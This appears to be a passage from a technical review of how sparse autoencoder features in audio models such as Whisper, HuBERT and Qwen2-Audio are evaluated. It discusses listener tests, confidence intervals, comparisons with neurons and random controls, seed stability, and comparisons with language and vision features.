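Diwan and colleagues ran the intruder test with Gemini as the judge. Each trial had ten clips that activated the feature and one that didn't, and Gemini found the intruder 43 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. This format is impractical for people. They can see eleven pictures at once, but listening to eleven clips of up to 20 seconds each could take more than three and a half minutes, and they would have to remember the first clip while hearing the last.

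Long trials are also bad at detecting a second meaning. Suppose a feature responds equally often to barks and sirens, and the intruder is a violin. If only one of the active clips is a siren, the siren and the violin are both odd clips, and even a perfect listener has to guess between them. A long trial is more likely to include at least two of each sound, in which case a perfect listener finds the violin and the trial doesn't reveal the second meaning.

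| Active clips per trial | Guessing | Score with one meaning | Score with two equal meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 100% | 99% |

Trials with two active clips and one intruder are quicker and more sensitive to polysemanticity. The intruder should be a top-activating clip for another feature, because a random recording might stand out for being noisy or nearly silent. All three clips should come from different recordings.

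Pach and colleagues studied image models by asking people which of two units was more coherent, and the same method could be used with sound. A listener would hear a few clips from each of two features and say which set has more in common. This would rank the features but not show how coherent each one is in absolute terms, because the listener has to choose one set even if both are incoherent.

### Choosing the clip that activates the feature

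In another design from vision research, people study images that strongly activate a unit and images that don't. They then see two new images and guess which one activates the unit. The score measures whether they learned something about the unit that holds for new inputs, even if they can't describe it.

Hearing research suggests that this format would detect more than written descriptions do. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) tested sounds that engineers had designed so that a speech recogniser would detect a command but people would hear only noise. When earlier researchers asked people to transcribe such sounds, almost nobody seemed to hear speech. In the 2020 study, listeners heard each sound forwards and backwards and chose which version contained speech. They were right 70.6 per cent of the time, and 63.8 per cent in a repeat of the experiment. An annotator may therefore be able to hear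 what a feature's clips share without being able to describe it.

The backwards version was a good comparison because it has the same length, loudness and frequencies as the original. Comparison clips for audio features need to be chosen with similar care. For an "s" feature, both new clips should contain the same speaker, one with an "s" at the centre and one with "sh". If the alternative were a violin, anyone who noticed that the examples contained speech would choose correctly.

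A trial with four active examples, four inactive ones and two new clips takes 20 seconds to play if each clip lasts two seconds. Ten trials for each of 50 features, with three listeners per trial, would take about eight hours of listening without replays or pauses. The new active clips should come from several activation levels, with a separate score for each level.

This test doesn't replace the odd-one-out test, because a feature can be predictable and still have two meanings. If the examples include both barks and sirens, listeners can learn that either sound activates the feature and choose correctly every time.

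### How many features to test

Suppose listeners judge the labels of 50 randomly chosen features and find 43 correct, or 86 per cent. Another random sample would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of this uncertainty, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.86$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 93 per cent. If the sample came from 5,000 named features, that range corresponds to roughly 3,700 to 4,650 correct labels. The interval doesn't cover features that a filter removed before sampling. It also doesn't apply to Faisal and colleagues' mean rating of 4.29 out of 5, which happens to be 86 per cent of the maximum, because a mean rating doesn't show how many names were correct.

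Samples of this size give only weak comparisons between two methods. If a second method labelled 38 of another 50 features correctly, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to 25. With 172 correct out of 200, the interval for a single method narrows to 81–90 per cent.

For a fixed number of judgements, spreading them over more features usually gives a better estimate for the dictionary as a whole, because a feature that confuses one listener will often confuse the others. If three people judge the same 50 labels, treating their 150 judgements as independent would wrongly shrink the interval to between 80 and 91 per cent, even though the study would still have sampled only 50 features. Singh and colleagues spread their judgements about as widely as possible, with about one per feature. Having several people judge a subset of the features would keep most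 of that advantage and also measure how well listeners agree.

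## Are dictionary features more interpretable than neurons?

Researchers train SAEs because they expect each feature to have fewer meanings than a neuron of the original model. The most direct evidence for this in audio comes from Qwen2-Audio, where the SAE scores much better on every measure that Faisal and colleagues report. But a weak baseline, or a test that suits one method better than the other, can also produce a large difference.

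### The comparison in Qwen2-Audio

Faisal and colleagues ran the raw activations of layer 26 through the same pipeline as the SAE features, from choosing clips to matching names with FSD50K tags.

| Measure | SAE features | Raw activations | SAE features, random clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest monosemanticity score | 9.33 | 1.14 | 2.13 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
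| F1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Raw activations scored even lower in earlier layers, with a highest monosemanticity score of 0.68 at layer 5 and 1.02 at layer 16.

Steering gave a similar result. Changing SAE features whose names suggested happiness moved Qwen2-Audio's answer from sad to happy in 68 per cent of recordings, while changing raw coordinates did so in 8 per cent. For the speaker's gender, the figures were 61 and 9 per cent.

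### Privileged bases

The raw activations in this comparison are the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, and nothing in a transformer requires those coordinates to match concepts. Each layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. Suppose someone rotates the whole space, so that every vector $x$ becomes $Rx$, and replaces each reading matrix $W$ with $WR^{\top}$. Then

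$$(WR^{\top})(Rx) = Wx$$

If we also rotate the writing matrices, the model gives the same outputs as before, apart from complications in the normalisation steps, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. The model's task gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates, so we have no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning.

An MLP's hidden layer is different, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes what the layer computes, and researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis.

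A privileged basis makes it possible for a neuron to represent one concept, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, one neuron in Whisper tiny responds to "j", "sh" and "ch". Residual-stream coordinates aren't completely arbitrary in practice, because common training algorithms such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately, which can make some coordinates unusual.

Faisal and colleagues showed that the SAE found better directions than the residual stream's default axes, but they did not test MLP neurons, which would be a harder baseline to beat. Reid and Sadov examined both MLP neurons and SAE features in Whisper tiny, but they did so by ear and did not score the two on a common measure.

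The steering result has the same limitation. A concept such as happiness probably corresponds to a direction combining many coordinates, so changing one coordinate has little effect. A fairer baseline would be a direction computed without an SAE, such as the difference between the average activations for happy and neutral speech.

Aparin and colleagues compared two ways of steering Whisper to stop it from detecting speech in recordings that contain none. Without steering, Whisper detected speech in 37 per cent of these recordings, averaged over three collections. Steering with a difference between average activations lowered this to about 22 per cent, and steering with 100 SAE features lowered it to about 12 per cent. In real speech, 5.3 per cent of words were transcribed wrongly with the first method and 5.5 per cent with the second. The SAE method had an extra setting to tune, the number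 of features, but it seems to have captured something useful that the simple difference missed. The result is for all 100 features together, so it doesn't show that any of them has one meaning.

### Why the raw activations score below chance

Random clips contain no information about a feature, so their highest score of 2.13 is roughly what chance produces. The best raw coordinate scored only 1.14, even though its clips were chosen for it. Polysemanticity would explain why raw coordinates score no better than chance, but it doesn't clearly explain why thousands of them all score worse.

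One possible reason is that raw activations can be negative, while the TopK features are usually zero. An SAE feature's bottom clips are recordings on which it is zero, but a raw coordinate's bottom clips are those on which it is most negative. These may have a lot in common, which lowers the score. A coordinate with four sirens at the top and four piano pieces at the bottom would score about zero, although each end has a clear meaning.

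Faisal and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the score for negative values. A simple remedy would be to split each coordinate into two units, one for positive values and one for negative, and compare each unit's top clips with the same random sample of recordings.

### Neurons in sound classifiers

Wu and colleagues made the broadest survey of neurons in audio models, but they had no SAE features to compare them with. They described 55,346 neurons in the classifier AST. Each of AST's 12 blocks has 3,072 hidden MLP neurons and two sets of 768 outputs that feed the residual stream. With the model's 50 output neurons, these add up to 55,346. If they counted this way, about a third of the neurons are residual-stream outputs, which have no privileged basis, and the results don't separate these from the rest.

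To decide which neurons were interpretable, they used k-means to sort the sentences from all their captions into 11 clusters. One cluster was mostly about repetitive, high-pitched sounds and another about traffic. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of the captions for its top five clips had a sentence in the same cluster.

In AST, which was trained on labelled sounds throughout, the share of uninterpretable neurons fell from the early blocks to the late ones. In the version of BEATs trained on unlabelled audio, with only its last layer trained on labels, the share stayed about the same across blocks. When Wu and colleagues trained all of BEATs on labels, neurons in its deeper layers became more focused. They conclude that training on labels gradually narrows what neurons respond to, while training without labels encourages polysemantic neurons. The trends were similar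 whether they used 10 or 20 top clips per neuron.

This test is fairly easy to pass by chance. If each caption had sentences in three of the 11 clusters, chosen at random, about a fifth of neurons would count as interpretable. With four clusters per caption, about half would. Unequal cluster sizes would raise both figures. The trend with depth is more informative than the percentages, because chance should affect all layers about equally.

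But the trend might arise because the test clips came from ESC-50, and the last stage of AST's training taught it to separate that dataset's 50 classes. Its late neurons might look less focused on other sounds. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with music, but again trained and tested the models on the same collection.

They also counted the adjectives in each neuron's summary, but this evidence is harder to interpret because they drew two different conclusions from low counts, and a low count can't support both without further evidence. In AST, the count fell with depth, which they took as a sign that neurons were becoming more focused. In BEATs with only the last layer trained on labels, the count was low throughout, and they took this as a sign that the neurons' top clips had little in common.

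If training does have this effect, the benefit of an SAE should depend on the model. There may be little for an SAE to separate in the late neurons of a classifier, and much more in HuBERT, which also learned without labels. A comparison on one model therefore can't show how large the advantage is in general.

### Vowels in HuBERT's own coordinates

Aparin and colleagues looked for the smallest number of units that could identify a vowel and found no advantage for the SAE. One or two SAE features were enough, but so were one or two coordinates of HuBERT's original residual-stream vectors. These coordinates are supposedly a weak baseline, and there were only 768 of them to choose from, compared with 6,144 SAE features. But telling apart a few vowels from five speakers is too easy a task to show which kind of unit is more monosemantic.

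The SAE had a clearer lead in erasing a vowel. With the regularised classifier, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 160 to 400 SAE features to erase one, but a larger number of the original coordinates. 160 features are only 3 per cent of the dictionary, while 160 coordinates would be a fifth of the 768. This suggests that the SAE concentrates information about a vowel in a smaller share of its units. However, the classifier's penalty hides some of the remaining information. It also makes the result depend on how large each unit's values are, so a fair comparison would first rescale all units to the same variance.

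### More units to choose from

An SAE can also look better simply because it has more units. As with the expert ratings, the comparison for Qwen2-Audio seems to be between the top 15 per cent of the 32,768 SAE features and all 4,096 raw coordinates.

If SAE features and raw coordinates had identical, normally distributed scores, the top 15 per cent of the features would still average about 1.5 standard deviations higher than all the coordinates. This selection could affect the names and their F1, because discarding the worst 85 per cent of features tends to produce better names.

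The number of units has much less effect on the highest score. Under the same assumption, the best of 32,768 units would score only about half a standard deviation higher than the best of 4,096, so the extra units can't explain the gap between 9.33 and 1.14. Typical units can be compared by drawing a random sample from each group without filtering either.

### Why sparse units have cleaner top clips

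A raw coordinate has some value on every token, and many sounds contribute to that value, whereas an SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens. This difference affects which clips rank highest, even if both units carry the same information about a sound.

Suppose barking adds 5 to a raw coordinate while it lasts, and everything else in the recordings makes the coordinate's average over a clip vary with a standard deviation of 1. If barking fills a tenth of a clip, it raises that clip's average by 0.5. With more than 118,000 clips, chance variation alone puts the top four clips about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so most of them will probably contain no barking. If an SAE feature responds to the same barks but stays at zero otherwise, its top four clips will all contain barking.

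The advantage of dictionary features over neurons is partly real. A unit that is inactive when its sound is absent is easier to understand, and SAEs are meant to produce such units. But some of the advantage comes from averaging activations over whole clips, because a dense unit's background activity throughout a clip can outweigh its response to a short sound.

A researcher can test whether sparsity or better directions make SAE features more coherent by making both kinds of unit equally sparse. The SAE for Qwen2-Audio allows at most 250 of its 32,768 features, or 0.8 per cent, to be active on a token. The researcher could set each raw coordinate to zero except on the 0.8 per cent of tokens where it is highest, then choose clips in the same way. If the coordinate's top clips became as coherent as those of the SAE features, the threshold would explain the difference. If they remained mixed,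 the SAE must have found better directions.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues studied how much a sparse dictionary can achieve without learning good directions. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAE weights restricted to random values, then labelled 200 features from each SAE and tested the labels by detection scoring.

Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on this test, where guessing would give 0.50. SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87 according to the paper's abstract, or 0.88 according to its main text. On a test that uses one feature to recognise a concept such as a profession or a language, the best restricted SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. They matched ordinary SAEs at editing facts in the model's output, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

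Keeping directions "close to random" leaves room for substantial learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction at exactly 0.8 can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large amount of learned alignment. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was free to learn anything. High interpretability in these SAEs is therefore less surprising than the word "frozen" suggests.

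Freezing the encoder is a stricter control for labels. Each feature then responds to a random direction, and the SAE learns only a threshold and a decoder. About 30 per cent of these features scored above 0.7, so a random direction with a threshold can look interpretable fairly often. But most of these features scored well below the average for trained features.

The trained SAEs' advantage is also clearer in the statistical tests than in the headline numbers. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

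### SAEs on artificial data

The finding that SAEs can explain 71 per cent of the variance while recovering at most 9 per cent of the true features needs a similar qualification. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were thousands of times more common than others. BatchTopK and two other types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, but TopK recovered 43 per cent. All four mainly found the most common features.

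The contrast was greater still when every feature was equally common, with TopK recovering 99.9 per cent and BatchTopK almost none. But TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where the restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one. The result is therefore weak grounds for favouring the Qwen2-Audio study, which used TopK, over the study of Whisper and HuBERT, which used BatchTopK.

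The artificial problem may also have been harder in one respect than the audio SAEs' task. It packed 32 features into each dimension, and nobody knows how many Whisper has per dimension. The bias towards common features is a more relevant concern for audio. An SAE trained on speech and music could represent vowels well and still miss a rare sound such as a sneeze.

### SAEs on untrained models

Another control randomises the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and test the descriptions.

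In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test can give low scores, since they fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input with fresh noise at every token. Random models retain information about their input, and an SAE can find interpretable features in that information even if the model has learned nothing.

Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The interpretability score doesn't measure how abstract a feature is, so a feature for the word "the" can score as well as one for sarcasm.

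Other studies did find differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found clearly higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because meaningful concepts are already rare in language input, which suits them to a sparse dictionary.

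*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compared SAE features from the trained Pythia-70m with those from a randomised copy and found only small similarities. Training therefore changes what an SAE finds, even where an interpretability score hardly changes. This fits the conclusion of Heap and colleagues, who object to relying on the scores but accept that some features reflect learned computation.

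### Features that depend on the random seed

A model's neurons are fixed, but its SAE features depend partly on the random seed used to initialise the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model uses.

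Aparin and colleagues trained their HuBERT SAEs again with a second seed. They counted a feature as stable if a feature in the other SAE was active on largely the same audio frames. They report in the abstract that over 50 per cent of features were consistent, but this holds only for some layers. On audiobook speech, the share was 7 per cent in layer 1, 29 per cent in layer 4, 70 per cent in layer 10 and 51 per cent in layer 12. On everyday sounds, it was 30 per cent in layer 12. These figures may understate the true stability because features that are seldom active on the test recordings can lower them.

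An unstable feature can still be monosemantic. One SAE might have a single feature for all sibilants while another has separate features for "s" and "sh", and each feature could match its label perfectly. But instability weakens the claim that the SAE has found the model's own units, and that claim is often the reason for preferring features to neurons.

### Why the controls matter for audio

Faisal and colleagues, Aparin and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues report no test with a randomised audio model or a partly frozen SAE. Their random baselines test narrower claims. Comparisons with random clips show that the choice of clips matters, and deleting random neurons shows that labels have some connection to what a classifier does. Aparin and colleagues also found that their highest-ranked features were more useful than random features from the same SAE for recognising accents and other properties.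 This shows that the ranking works, but not that the SAE needed a trained model.

The result for random language models might be even more pronounced in audio. An "s" has strong high frequencies, a vowel has most of its energy at lower frequencies, and silence has almost no energy. These differences are already in the spectrogram that Whisper receives, and they would survive a lot of random processing. An SAE on an untrained Whisper encoder could therefore have precise features for "s" and for silence. It would be less likely to have a feature for the same vowel spoken by both a child and a man, whose voices differ greatly in pitch and resonance.

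### A fairer test

A decisive comparison would use one encoder layer, one set of recordings and several kinds of unit:

| Units | What a comparison with them tests |
|---|---|
| MLP neurons | whether an SAE improves on a privileged basis |
| The same activations after a random rotation | whether the neurons' own axes are special |
| SAE trained on those activations | the claim itself |
| SAE of the same size with a frozen random encoder | whether the SAE needs to learn directions |
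| SAE trained on a copy of the encoder with random weights | whether the features reflect what the encoder learned |

The researcher would draw 500 units at random from each group, excluding only those that are never active, and treat positive and negative values as separate units. Each unit would count as active on the same share of frames, perhaps the 0.5 per cent where its activation is strongest. Otherwise, an SAE feature could have higher precision just because it is active less often.

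Labels would come from forced alignments for speech and from tagged recordings for other sounds. They would include both narrow labels, such as "s", and broad ones, such as "sibilant". The researcher would choose each unit's label using one set of speakers and measure its precision on another. With 500 units per group, the 95 per cent interval for a difference in the share of monosemantic units would extend at most about 6 percentage points either way. Since many units may respond to sounds that aren't on any list of labels, listeners should also do the odd-one-out test on a subset of units, without knowing which group a clip came from.

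If the trained SAE beat the MLP neurons and both random controls, the claim would hold for that layer. If it beat the neurons but only matched the SAE on the random encoder, its features would be easier to label than neurons but would not reveal anything the encoder had learned. If the neurons did as well as the SAE once both were equally sparse, the threshold would explain any advantage the SAE had over the unthresholded neurons. Repeating the test on Whisper, HuBERT and a sound classifier would show whether the answer depends on how the model was trained, as the results of Wu and colleagues suggest.

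## Comparing audio features with language and vision features

A test of that kind would show whether sparse features are more monosemantic than neurons inside an audio model, but not whether they are as monosemantic as the features of language and vision models. Published figures don't show this either, because studies of text, images and sound measure different things.

### Units, labels and judges

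A language SAE receives one vector per token, and an SAE on Whisper or HuBERT receives 50 per second of audio. Some vision SAEs receive one vector per picture, as in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026). A feature that is active on 1 per cent of vectors therefore fires on one token in a hundred, half a second in every 50 seconds of audio, or one picture in a hundred.

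Tokens and images have exact boundaries, but the boundaries of a phone have to be estimated. If a forced aligner supplied the labels, a perfect phone feature would reach a precision of only about 0.87 on TIMIT. The Arabic text feature of Bricken and colleagues reached 0.98 at high activation. Misplaced boundaries alone could explain a gap of that size between a speech feature and a text feature.

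The judge matters at least as much. The closest to a controlled comparison is Koriagin and colleagues' test of CosyVoice3, which used the same model and judge for text and speech features. Even there, the gap between 92 per cent for text and 65 per cent for speech can't be read as a difference in monosemanticity, because Gemini may be worse at judging short clips than text.

### Detection scores for text and images

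Language researchers have no single score either. Feldhus and Kopf sort the existing measures into five families, from simulation to human ratings. Detection is the easiest to adapt to other modalities, because the judge only has to say whether a label applies to an example.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one family of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B averaged about 0.70 to 0.72 on this type of score. Meissen and colleagues adapted the test to images of faces and tissue samples and to satellite images, using up to 100 images that activate each feature and 100 that do not.

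| Study | Material | What the test measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | text | whether a label predicts activity in a passage | 0.90 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | text | whether a label predicts activity in a passage | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Meissen and colleagues | images | whether a label predicts activity on an image | F1 of 0.67 to 0.71 at the best settings |
| Diwan and colleagues | speech | whether a label predicts activity in an utterance | 0.63 |
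| Faisal and colleagues | sound clips | whether names resemble the tags of a dataset | F1 of 0.60 |

The two text results come from the same language model, yet they differ by almost 0.2. Sparsity may be one reason. An SAE from Ghosh and colleagues had about 1,300 of its 16,384 features active on an average token, compared with 50 of 6,144 in AudioSAE, and a feature that fires so often is harder to describe in a phrase. Training data also affects the score. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activation vectors chosen to be far apart rather than at random, the score rose in 79 per cent of matched comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

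Meissen and colleagues show how much the labelling procedure affects scores. On faces, using 24 example images instead of one raised the F1 from 0.48 to 0.61. On satellite images, labels made from the most strongly activating examples scored 0.65, and those made from a broader range scored 0.71. The strongest examples can be unrepresentative. Meissen and colleagues suggest that a feature for pale staining in tissue could peak on empty slides. An audio feature for quiet speech could similarly peak on silence. Faisal and colleagues make each label from only four top clips, so choosing different clips might also change their results.

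The F1 of 0.60 in the last row measures something different from the image scores, although the numbers are close. The image scores measure whether each label predicts its own feature's activity, and guessing gives 0.5. The Qwen2-Audio score measures how well feature names match a dataset's tags, and it covers only features already selected for their high monosemanticity scores.

The highest monosemanticity score in that study, 9.33, is for a single feature and is measured on an open-ended scale, so it can't be compared with Pach and colleagues' averages for SAE features in a vision model, which were 0.23 or 0.62 depending on the embedding model.

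Embedding scores can change how models rank even within vision. Filus and Pokuciński scored SAEs for three image models in 18 configurations, using each model's own embeddings. CLIP came first in all 18, but with their alternative score, which compares lists of active features, BLIP2 came first in five. In one of their examples, a feature that responded to animals, textures, boats and food got a higher embedding score than one that responded to islands and musical instruments. If the choice of embeddings can reorder three image models, we can't use scores from CLAP and CLIP to tell whether sounds or images give cleaner features.

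### Erasing a concept from speech and from text

Aparin and colleagues say that erasing a speech concept takes hundreds to thousands of features, while tens are enough to remove notions such as gender or occupation from a language model. They attribute the difference to greater redundancy in audio and to the way phonetic and other vocal information is spread over many features.

However, the text paper they cite, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, is about making a model unable to answer questions about a subject. That is a different task from hiding a person's gender, and both differ from making a vowel unrecognisable. A written biography may reveal gender through a few words such as "she", whereas a voice carries cues to it in almost every voiced sound.

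The studies also define erasure differently. Aparin and colleagues train a new classifier after each removal and stop when it can no longer recognise the concept. Ghosh and colleagues use the standard language benchmark. One of its tests deletes a small set of features and checks whether a misleading correlation, such as that between gender and profession, disappears while the intended classification still works. Another checks whether a model loses knowledge of a subject without getting worse at unrelated tasks. A model can pass either test while its activations still contain information about the concept.

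Whether researchers retrain the classifier after deleting features could alone explain a gap between tens and thousands of features. Suppose 1,000 features each carry some evidence of gender, and a classifier puts nearly all its weight on 20 of them. Deleting those 20 ruins that classifier, but a new one can learn to use the other 980. For the same SAE, researchers would then need to delete 20 features if they keep the classifier fixed, and close to 1,000 if they retrain it.

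The count also depends on the classifier's settings. For the vowels in HuBERT, it was 1,152 without a penalty on large weights and 160 to 400 with one. The way researchers suppress features may also change the count. AudioSAE's experiments set features to zero, but Fereidouni and colleagues found that partially weakening SAE features gave more precise control over concepts in language models. Their best method adjusts the suppression to how a feature behaves when the concept is present, which removes the concept with the smallest loss in the model's ability to predict text.

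A classifier can use more feature activations from a long recording than from a single text token, which has only its own active features. For tests on whole recordings, Aparin and colleagues represent each feature by its highest value over all frames. A three-second clip has 150 frames with about 50 active features each, or about 7,500 activations. Hundreds of features can therefore have a maximum above zero, and any of them might carry some information about the speaker's accent.

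Some of AudioSAE's results are closer to the "tens" of features reported for text. About 10 to 150 features held most of the information needed for binary tasks such as telling male from female voices. If the text figure counts the features a classifier mainly relies on, this range is a better match than the roughly 2,000 features needed to remove the information completely.

Speech concepts may still be more spread out, since even the lowest vowel count, 160, is above the tens. Testing this would require running the same experiment on written biographies and on recorded voices, with the same classifier, penalty and stopping point. Ghosh and colleagues found that unlearning scores were the most sensitive of their measures to how an SAE was built, so each version of the experiment would need several SAEs.

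### AudioSAE's overlap measure

To compare the features of two SAEs, Aparin and colleagues run both on the same recordings and note the frames on which each feature is active. The overlap of features $a$ and $b$ is

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{\text{frames where both are active}}{\text{frames where at least one is active}}$$

Two features match if their overlap, the number of frames they share divided by the number where either is active, exceeds 0.5. If each is active on 1,000 frames, they must share at least 667 to match. Sharing 600 gives an overlap of only 600/1,400, or 0.43.

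Under this rule, a split feature also counts as lost. If a second SAE splits an "s" feature equally between men's and women's voices, its overlap with either half is exactly 0.5, so the original feature has no match.

The measure ignores how strongly features activate and which directions they add to the activation vector, but it works between different models, whose activation spaces have no shared coordinates.

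### Stability across seeds in HuBERT

For each HuBERT layer, Aparin and colleagues counted how many of the 6,144 features had a match in the SAE trained from a second seed. They also compared each SAE with a copy saved halfway through training.

| HuBERT layer | Second seed, speech | Second seed, everyday sounds | Second seed, music | Same SAE halfway through training, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
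| 1 | 419 | 447 | 363 | 1,532 |
| 4 | 1,768 | 1,395 | 1,517 | 2,495 |
| 7 | 2,930 | 2,292 | 2,537 | 3,637 |
| 10 | 4,295 | 2,725 | 3,390 | 5,049 |
| 12 | 3,164 | 1,826 | 2,267 | 4,340 |

The abstract's figure of over 50 per cent, or 3,072 features, holds only for layers 10 and 12 on speech, only for layer 10 on music, and for none of these layers on everyday sounds. The paper does not compare seeds for Whisper.

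From layer 4 on, fewer features match on music and everyday sounds than on speech. The features for these sounds may be less stable, but their samples are also shorter. Each lasts less than half an hour, compared with over four hours for speech, so rare features have less chance to match.

The last column shows that only a quarter of layer 1's features matched an earlier version of the same SAE. Many were therefore still changing in the second half of training, or were too sensitive to small shifts for this measure to match them. Longer training might raise the layer's low agreement between seeds.

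### Seed dependence in language models

Language researchers have tested this with many more seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature there. The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

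This doesn't show that text features are more stable than HuBERT's, because similar directions and overlapping activity are different criteria. Results for language models are also hard to compare with each other. Paulo and Belrose's much lower figure of 30 per cent came from a larger dictionary, a different model and a stricter way of matching features.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. Stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Deleting unstable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

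Labels also worked better for stable features, which had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. Selecting features that recur across seeds could therefore raise the average quality of an SAE's labels, but in audio it might also remove good features for rare sounds such as sneezes.

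Together, the directions of the unstable features lay mostly in a limited part of the activation space that was similar from seed to seed, so these features were not simply noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same plane using different pairs of axes, with no axis in one pair matching an axis in the other. The low agreement in HuBERT's first layer could have the same cause, but AudioSAE's measure can't show this because it compares features one at a time. This could be tested by checking whether the directions of the unmatched features in each SAE cover the same part of the space.

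The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens, counting features as matching only if they agreed closely in both the encoder and the decoder. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. Pairs that matched less closely could have unrelated labels. In one pair, one label described medical topics and the other described mathematical expressions and code.

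AudioSAE's training set is nominally the same size as the language SAE's, at 500 million vectors (200,000 batches of 2,500 frames), but neighbouring audio frames are often nearly identical. About 40 per cent of the audio, or 1,100 hours, was speech, which at 150 words a minute comes to only about 10 million words. By that measure, AudioSAE was trained on far less linguistic variety than the language SAE. It is not known how more varied audio would affect stability.

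### Duplicates and neighbouring layers

Aparin and colleagues used the same overlap rule to count duplicate features within an SAE and features that recur in a later layer. They compared the results with Gemma Scope, a published set of 16,384-feature SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models.

| Model | Layers tested | Features with a duplicate | Features that recur in the next layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
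| HuBERT, on speech | 1, 4, 7, 10, 12 | 0.4 to 6% | 1 to 24% |
| Whisper, on speech | 1, 4, 7, 10, 12 | 4 to 13% | 10 to 44% |
| Gemma Scope, on text | 2, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 17 to 48% | 18 to 21% |

Gemma Scope had 4,741 duplicates in layer 2, 7,825 in layer 6, 3,174 in layer 12, 7,115 in layer 18 and 2,734 in layer 24. Aparin and colleagues conclude that their own SAEs are less redundant, which is true by this count. This doesn't show that audio is less redundant than text, because Gemma Scope's dictionaries are larger and have more room for near-copies. The counts also depend on how much text is sampled, since two features that each fire only once in the sample, on the same token, count as perfect duplicates.

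Whisper's first layer also had more duplicate features on music than on speech, with 1,368 features (22 per cent) having a duplicate on music, compared with 13 per cent on speech. The comparison between layers has a further problem, because the tested layers are four to six apart in Gemma and two or three apart in the audio models.

Few duplicates don't make features monosemantic. A dictionary in which every feature responded to its own unique mixture of sounds would have none.

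### Features shared by HuBERT and Whisper

Very few features match between the two speech models. On speech, 50 features match in layer 1 and 180 (3 per cent of the dictionary) in layer 12. In the last layer, only 13 match on everyday sounds and 6 on music. Aparin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on different data and with different objectives.

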